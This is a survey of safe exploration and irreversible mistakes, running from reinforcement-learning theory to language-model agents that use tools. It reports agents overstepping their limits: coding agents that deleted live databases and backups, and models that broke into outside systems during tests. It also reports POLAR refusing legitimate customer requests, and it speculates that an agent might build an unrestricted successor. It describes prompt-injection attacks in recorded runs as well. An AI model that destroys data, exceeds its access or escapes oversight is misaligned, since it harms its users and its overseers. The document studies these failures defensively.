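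Theorists usually say an agent learns if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero as it runs longer. Here the average is at least a quarter of a point in one of the worlds, however long the agent runs. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a similar pair of worlds in which two actions swap roles. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

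A planner doesn't have this problem because its action model includes the red button's effects. Without a model, an agent can be guaranteed the best reward only under an assumption that rules out one of the worlds or gives the agent a way to tell them apart. Otherwise, any guarantee must allow for less than the best reward.

### Assuming that every state can be left

Most reinforcement-learning theory rules out the world in which red breaks the machine. Plaut and colleagues describe several ways it does this. Some theorems assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and others assume that the environment regularly resets. Still others compare the agent's performance only with the best still possible from its current state, so an agent that has broken the machine counts as doing perfectly, because nothing it could do now would earn more.

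These assumptions make reckless exploration reasonable. Moldovan and Abbeel describe R-MAX, an algorithm that plans as if every action it doesn't know well earned a bonus equal to the highest possible reward. R-MAX would soon press red. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter. In this literature, a trap is any state that permanently reduces the agent's long-run reward.

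The assumption holds for many simulators and for software that can be restored from a copy, but not for a surgical robot. Moldovan and Abbeel object that researchers present it as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems would break before exploring much.

### What happens to agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). They studied asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do almost as well as possible from wherever they are, in every world that a computer program could simulate. One such agent, Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more (*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, 2019).

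Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent must try everything, again and again. Suppose that the red button is usually harmless but has a 1% chance of destroying the agent at each press:

1. Suppose the agent presses red three times and then never again.
2. There is a possible world that behaves exactly like the real one so far, but in which a fourth press would bring the highest possible reward for ever.
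3. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it never presses red a fourth time in that world either. It then misses the best reward for ever, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.
4. The agent must therefore keep pressing red. The same argument applies after any number of presses, and to any other course of action that remains available.
5. The chance of surviving 500 presses is less than 1%, and it approaches zero as the presses continue.

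The proof assumes that the real world never offers near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. Under this assumption, the agent is certain either to destroy itself or to lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues count losing that ability as incapacitation, since almost anyone with ordinary freedom of action could destroy themselves.

The theorem gives no timescale, so the disaster might come long after anyone would have switched the agent off. An agent can also avoid the disaster by not trying to be optimal in every possible world. In another example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another might start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward, and it values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's.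 Trying the uncertain action at the start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is below 1%, and the agent does best to stop trying. The agent may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable.

### Exploring only where the agent can probably get back

Moldovan and Abbeel's test requires a high enough chance of returning home, calculated from the agent's current beliefs about which worlds are likely. An agent that thinks the two red-button worlds equally likely and must be 90% sure of getting back never presses red. It loses nothing by this if red breaks the machine, but misses out on 500 points if red unlocks it.

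Simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of permitted states isn't enough, because a risk that is acceptable once may be unacceptable if repeated. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough either, because the agent may not know which way it is. Suppose a one-way door leads to a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit. An agent that can't tell the exits apart has only a 50% chance of choosing the way home, even though one certainly exists.

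Averaging the possible worlds can also mislead. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 50% chance of opening it, so an agent that keeps trying will almost certainly get out. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck for ever.

Applying the test exactly is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm uses the averaged model and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty adds up, over the possible results of an action, the average amount by which each result's true probability might fall short of the averaged one. For the door, "opens" and "stays shut" each contribute 0.25, so the penalty is 0.5 per attempt. This lowers the calculated chance of getting out to 0, although the real chance is 50%. The method never overstates the chance of return, but it can forbid exploration that meets the requirement.

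This guarantee is only as reliable as the agent's beliefs. An agent that is wrongly confident the door opens will walk in. The beliefs also have to connect different states, so the agent can learn about a place before going there.

### Assuming that danger changes gradually

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* makes such a connection by assuming that similar states are about equally dangerous. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a few states known to be safe:

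1. It measures how safe its surroundings are. A statistical model called a Gaussian process turns the measurements into estimates with margins of error.
2. It works out which other states must be safe. For instance, if a place is at least 3 units above the safety limit, and safety changes by at most 1 unit per metre, everywhere within 3 metres is safe.
3. It keeps only those states that it can reach and return from without passing through a state that might be unsafe.
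4. Among the states whose measurement might enlarge the safe region, it goes to the one it is least certain about, and repeats the process.

With a probability the user can set close to 1, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen precision. It will never find a safe area that lies beyond a dangerous one.

SafeMDP was tested on a simulated Mars rover, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a steep hill and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck early, and one that ignored the slopes tried to cross the crater's edge. However, the experiment used less cautious settings than the theorem requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

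SafeMDP also needs much of an action model, since it must be given the outcome of every action and learns only which places are dangerous. Assuming gradual change is reasonable for slopes or temperatures, as long as someone knows how quickly they can change. It is a poor assumption for software, where two commands that differ by one character can have completely different effects.

### Asking a mentor

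The agent can also ask somebody who knows more. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any single move to an advisor and watch the result. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small chance of choosing a best action in every state.

The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor's behaviour, and drops any that become too unlikely. It picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more likely ones, and follows the best plan for it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action can't lead into a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

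Suppose the advisor knows what the red button does and, if red unlocks the machine, presses red at least 10% of the time. If the advisor presses red even once, the agent learns that red is safe. A run of 44 green presses would have less than a 1% chance of happening if red unlocked the machine, so after seeing one, the agent can dismiss that possibility with little risk.

For an agent that plans about *H* steps ahead, total regret grows at most like *H*<sup>3/4</sup>, and the number of delegations at most like *H*<sup>1/4</sup>. If *H* is 100 million, the bounds are 1 million for regret and 100 for delegations, before constant factors. The constants can be large because they grow roughly with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. The theorem also requires finitely many states and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. These conditions are realistic for a small machine but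 not for a city street.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations. They assume that the mentor's advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one. If π(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, and μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe there, then

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x′*‖,

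where ‖*x* − *x′*‖ is the distance between the situations and *L* limits how quickly advice loses its value.

Having a mentor who never causes a catastrophe isn't enough to guarantee that the agent avoids one. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent with such a mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks to zero. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others.

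For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps and *L* = 1, a wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But an agent that has asked about very few sections has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong about half the time. After 500,000 wrong guesses, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

The outcome is much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and the agent knows what family of patterns to consider. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, and asks for help unless it has seen the mentor choose that action in a similar situation. Wrong predictions are rare, and the agent acts on one only in a situation similar to one where the mentor took the same action, so each adds little risk. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for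 help both approach zero.

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that must also earn reward, in a world without resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and lives a separate life, so an agent that breaks the machine is charged for everything the mentor goes on to earn. Over *T* steps, both the regret and the number of requests for help grow at most roughly like

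*T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>,

where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a state. If *T* is a million, and constant factors are ignored, the formula allows requests on 3% of steps for *n* = 1, 53% for *n* = 10 and 93% for *n* = 100. With *n* = 10, the share falls to a tenth only after 10<sup>22</sup> steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent examples in advance could greatly reduce the need for help.

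The agent must also be able to tell reliably when a situation is unfamiliar, which remains a major unsolved problem. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of similarity would have to treat the two spots as very different.

Supervision is a fairly realistic assumption where people already provide it, such as in an operating theatre or a car with a backup driver. It is less realistic when thousands of agents work at once, or when an agent needs an answer faster than a person can give one. The mentor must also be able to cope with whatever situation the agent has got into.

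### Treating anything new as a threat

Cohen and colleagues responded to their negative result with Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its requests become ever rarer. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor. It also outperformed Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

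Mentee, however, is safe only when it explores. When it acts on its own judgement, it can still misjudge a new situation and destroy itself. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address this by making the agent pessimistic. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of −*L*, for some large *L*, is also possible. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new.

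A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected average reward falls to −1 or below. If the agent thinks there is a probability *p* of getting −*L* from now on, this average is at most

1 − (*L* + 1) *p*.

With *L* = 1,000, the mentor therefore takes over whenever *p* is about 0.2% or more. The mentor also takes over at random for short periods so the agent can learn from it. The chance that such a period starts is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1 million.

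Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor or better almost all the time. They also proved that it will never be the first to cause an event *E* if

*L* ≥ 2<sup>*K*(*E*) + *C*</sup>,

where *K*(*E*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and *C* is a constant. If the mentors never cause a particular catastrophe, and *L* is large enough, the agent never will either. Nobody has to describe the catastrophe to the agent, because it avoids all sufficiently simple events that haven't happened before.

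Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the *L* required to protect against it, and the theorem's limit on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to *L*. An event that takes 100 bits to describe could require an *L* of more than 10<sup>30</sup>, which would make the limit too high to be much use in practice.

The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, so any real version would have to approximate it. Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments on whether a useful balance between safety and performance exists. They note that the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve something that its mentors can't. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

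### Doing nothing when in doubt

An agent without a mentor may still be able to decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that receives one case after another. It can abstain, which always earns 0, or apply a policy that works well in familiar cases. Applying the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes gradually between similar cases, so large losses can occur only in cases that differ greatly from familiar ones.

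Liaw and Plaut proved that caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar cases are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first case it sees can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms do this because they begin by trying every action once.

They also proved that caution does not always work. Suppose the agent will see *T* cases, all at distance *T* from anything familiar. In one possible world, acting always earns 1. In another, it loses about *L* × *T* each time, where *L* is how fast the reward can fall with distance. An agent that never acts misses *T* points in the good world, and one that acts even once loses about *L* × *T* in the bad world, so, as with the red button, no rule does well in both.

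Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only in a trusted region around the familiar cases, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows that acting does harm. If the cases keep coming from one fixed distribution, the average regret per case approaches zero. As with asking for help, the bound gets much worse as the number of features grows, so it is useful mainly for problems with few features. The trusted region also expands with the number of cases the agent expects to see, so an agent that expects more cases may accept larger individual losses.

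The algorithm works only if abstaining is safe. This assumption is reasonable for a program that can postpone a decision until the next working day. A self-driving car would need a manoeuvre, such as pulling over, that is safe wherever the car is.

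## Do language-model agents recognise and avoid irreversible mistakes?

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, such as commands that edit files, change databases or send messages. It usually has plain-language descriptions of these tools but no formal action model, so the language model itself has to judge whether a task is possible and whether it could undo a mistake.

### Recognising impossible tasks

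*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested this with planning problems described in ordinary language. A formal version of each problem, hidden from the models, determined which actions were possible and whether a plan existed. Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. The researchers made these by slightly changing solvable tasks, for instance by removing the only truck in a package's destination city.

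GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each tried every task in nine ways. In six, the model had to write a complete plan at once, with a different prompting method each time. In the other three, it acted step by step and could look up the current state at any time. In all nine, it could answer that the task was unsolvable.

The models detected the dead end in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks (8.9%). In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, they wrongly claimed once that no plan existed. Of the 22 correct answers from models that planned in advance, 13 came from a single task, in which a robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. The delete relaxation would detect both this dead end and the missing truck immediately.

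Models that acted step by step looked up the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. An attempt ended when a model tried an action whose precondition was false, and this accounted for about nine in ten of these models' failures on unsolvable tasks.

All four models were old by then. The researchers deliberately chose models without training in long reasoning, because the prompting methods they were testing had been designed for such models. Newer models do much better on at least some impossible tasks. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, gave 15 models 800 travel requests, of which 267 were impossible for one of three reasons:

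- The request named a hotel, attraction or type of car that didn't exist.
- It required a direct flight on a route that no airline served.
- The budget was below the cost of the cheapest possible trip.

A refusal counted as a success only if it gave the right reason. GPT-5.6 succeeded on 97.0% of the impossible requests, Kimi-K2.5 on 93.6%, and the weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on 23.2%. This score doesn't penalise refusals of solvable requests, but a model that refused too readily would do badly on those. GPT-5.6 also did best on the solvable requests, though it produced a flawless plan for only 46.2% of them.

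A database search can reveal a missing hotel or flight, so these cases are easier than many dead ends. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the kind of impossibility matters a great deal. It reports how often models refused 100 tasks that had been made unsolvable in four ways. The table shows four of the 12 models, all released in 2025.

| Model | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Missing tool | Inaccessible image or video |
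|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |

Each of the 12 models refused at least 60% of the contradictory tasks, but their refusal rates for tasks with missing information ranged from 6% to 65%. A contradiction is visible in the request itself, whereas detecting missing information requires a model to work out what it will need later.

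In all three tests, the unsolvable tasks were impossible from the start. An agent also has to notice when its own next action would make a solvable task impossible, and good results on these tests don't show that it can.

### When agents destroy data

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, as saying that a single call to the cloud provider Railway also deleted the backups stored with the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

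According to Particle News' *Claude-powered agent wipes PocketOS production database and backups*, the agent had found an access token that gave it unlimited permissions, and Railway's interface didn't require confirmation. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the lost data, which was possible only because the deletion call hadn't reached its off-site backups. It also introduced a delay before deletions become final.

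In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test version. Backups saved only part of the data. The same command would have been harmless on a test database, so the agent could have fully understood the command and still made this mistake. In September, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

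Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that common tests encourage agents to go ahead when they should stop. An agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets the same score as one that checked, while an agent that stops to ask may get nothing. They propose a separate program that blocks a tool call when the call lacks required information, the agent can't confirm something the call depends on, or nobody has approved a high-impact step. The agent must then ask the user, make one limited check, or hand the task over.

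The program blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions in its developers' own preliminary test, which covered 144 scenarios and seven families of models. Between 75% and 92% of authorised scenarios remained usable. However, the program can ask for approval of high-impact steps only if somebody has decided which steps those are.

### Labelling tools by reversibility

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed five labels for this purpose:

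| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent. |
| R1, restorable | Somebody has recorded the earlier state, the agent can put it back without help, and no outsider has seen the change. |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost. |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person or an unknown amount of effort. Changes to access rights also belong here. |
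| R4, irreversible | The call reveals information, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nothing can make up for. |

Of the 536 tools whose labels were drafted with the help of AI, 333 are R0 and 115 are R4. A label can depend on how the agent uses a tool, so a file edit that only shows a preview counts as R0. A message to outsiders is R4 even if the agent can delete it later, because somebody may already have read it. Any tool without a label also counts as R4. By default, the program asks a person before every call labelled R2 or higher.

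It is unclear how many labels are right. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft labels and 67 were higher. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat either set as correct.

They also tested whether some standard ways of undoing an action work, and found that the answer often depends on the circumstances:

- **Files.** Restoring a saved copy worked if nobody had edited the file since the agent's change. Otherwise it erased the later edits. A program that merged the versions kept edits to a different paragraph, and stopped without changing anything if both edits affected the same line.
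- **Databases.** Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody else had added. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a check that only compared the two states would have missed the loss.
- **Version control.** In Git, which programmers use to keep track of changes, undoing a commit normally restored the earlier state. If the commit completed a merge, however, the undo lost Git's record that a merge had been in progress.
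- **Browser tabs.** Reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three recovered unsaved text from an editor with formatting.

To see how often the labels would interrupt an agent, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained hidden instructions from an attacker. In 29 successful attacks, they could identify the action that carried out the attack. Their program would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a rule of asking before every change would have caught 18.

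The other 11 depended on a rule about sequences of calls. Once the agent has read data, the program treats any tool that could send data out as R4, even one that only opens a web page. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the program would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, so the labels didn't reduce interruptions. The comparison can't show how an agent would have continued if somebody had refused a request.

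### Looking for a way back before acting

POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, looks for a way to undo each change before allowing it. Somebody first has to write down which tools undo which others, under what conditions, and what the user loses in the process. During the task, POLAR works out the current state from the database and the calls made so far, and then:

1. It looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed change.
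2. It scores each call in that sequence between 0 and 1. An exact reversal can score 1, cancelling for a fee scores less, and a change with no remedy scores 0.
3. It gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. It refuses the proposed change if the score is below 0.8 or if it finds no complete sequence.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models that played customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran each combination of model and business 150 times and scored how well the agent completed its tasks from 0 to 1. POLAR improved the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations. With the airline, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two strongest did worse. With the shop, five of the six did worse. POLAR often refused returns and exchanges there, although customers can have good reasons to ask for them.

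POLAR's airline results may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. One version of POLAR accepted only exact reversals. None of the airline's tools had an exact reversal, so this version refused almost every change, yet it gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same experiment. Preventing weak models from changing bookings may have been enough to produce the gain. Task scores also don't show how much harm POLAR prevented, and POLAR never carries out the undo sequence to check that it works.

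### Undoing actions afterwards

Other systems let the agent act and clean up if something goes wrong. They build on sagas, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that booked a flight and then a hotel to match it should cancel the hotel first.

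As Kang and colleagues describe SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken. It treats each attempted repair as a unit and decides whether to keep it by measuring how severe the fault is. If it rejects the repair, a separate undo agent reverses the actions on the stack, starting with the most recent.

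Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach. It improved the average score in 7 of the 18 combinations, and POLAR outscored it on airline tasks with the four weaker models. Because they tested an adaptation, these results provide little evidence of how well SagaLLM itself works.

Compensation can leave permanent effects. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi class a message to outsiders as irreversible. A correction can't make the recipient forget the first message, so it may be enough if that message gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it revealed a password.

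Zhai and colleagues developed a method for handling instructions that the user changes halfway through a task. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact reversal. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for what came after it as far as possible, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, the method did about as well as starting again and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But if the conflicting action is irreversible, no method can fully satisfy the new instructions, however capable the model.

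### Saving the whole environment

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, describe a system that can return an agent's whole working environment to an earlier point. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated area with its own files and running programs, and its requests to outside services go through Planarian:

1. Between tool calls, Planarian can freeze the sandbox and save its files and running programs. It normally copies only what has changed since the last save.
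2. When the agent changes an outside database, Planarian keeps the old contents of the affected rows and records which rows changed.
3. To return to a saved point, it undoes the database changes in reverse order and restores the files and programs.
4. It tells the agent which state it is now in, but doesn't erase the agent's memory of the failed attempt.

An agent that can return to saved points can do much of what a planner does when it abandons a failed branch and learns from it. In a version of the video game Mario, such an agent scored 15 times as high within 100 steps as one that couldn't go back.

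Planarian also adds little running time. When Guo and colleagues replayed recorded tool calls, it added 1% to the total time on nine system-administration tasks, less than 3% on 16 software-building tasks and 3% on 50 database tasks. Saving the whole sandbox every time added 20% on the system-administration tasks and 59% on the software-building tasks.

Planarian rejects any request to a system outside the sandbox unless it can undo the effects. The prototype can undo only certain database changes, so it would block an email. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses. If someone is, restoring an earlier state could erase their work, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

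### When two reversible actions are final together

Suppose an agent has a file and an up-to-date backup. The agent can delete either one, restore the file from the backup, or make a new backup from the file.

| What exists now | After deleting the file | After deleting the backup |
|---|---|---|
| File and backup | The agent can restore the file. | The agent can make a new backup. |
| Only the file | Nothing is left. | – |
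| Only the backup | – | Nothing is left. |

Deleting either the file or its backup is reversible while the other copy exists. Once both are gone, neither can be recovered, because restoring the file requires the backup and making a backup requires the file.

A fixed label for each action can't deal with this, because whether a deletion is final depends on which other copies exist at the time. If deleting either copy is labelled reversible, the agent may delete both and lose the data, but if it is labelled irreversible, the agent has to ask before deleting even a spare copy. Waghmare and Sufi's rule about sequences considers earlier calls, but it is designed to detect data that might leave the system, not the loss of a last copy.

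A program that checks the state again before each action can catch the second deletion. But if the agent proposes both deletions together and the program checks them before either has happened, both look reversible. Taking the lowest score in a sequence, as POLAR does, doesn't help if every step has a high score. A stack of compensating actions also fails unless it has kept its own copy of the data, because undoing the second deletion would require making a backup from a file that no longer exists.

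Judging actions one at a time resembles how *h*<sup>1</sup> evaluates facts individually. Labelling the two deletions as a pair would expose the loss, much as *h*<sup>2</sup> detects dead ends by checking facts in pairs.

But a label ignores the state, while *h*<sup>1</sup> starts from it. If a program with an action model predicted the state after the second deletion, *h*<sup>1</sup> would be enough to show that the file could never return. It would need *h*<sup>2</sup> if the two deletions competed for the same means of recovery. Suppose there are two files and no backups, but the storage company will restore one deleted file, once:

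- After one deletion, the agent can still get back to having both files.
- After two, it can recover either file but not both.
- *h*<sup>1</sup> misses this because it ignores that the first recovery uses up the offer, so both files seem recoverable.
- *h*<sup>2</sup> finds that the agent can't have a recovered file and an unused offer at the same time. It would need both to recover the other file, so *h*<sup>2</sup> detects the dead end.

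With three files and two recoveries, the program would need *h*<sup>3</sup>, as it did for the truck with 3 units of fuel.

A simpler solution for the file and its backup is to remove the agent's permission to delete or overwrite the backup. None of the agent's remaining actions can then lead from a state with a backup to one without, so the states with a backup form a trap, in this case a useful one. As long as the agent can still restore from the backup, it can delete the file repeatedly without losing it for good. The protection has to cover every tool the agent can use, including any that delete the backup as a side effect. At PocketOS, a single call deleted both the database and the backups stored with it.
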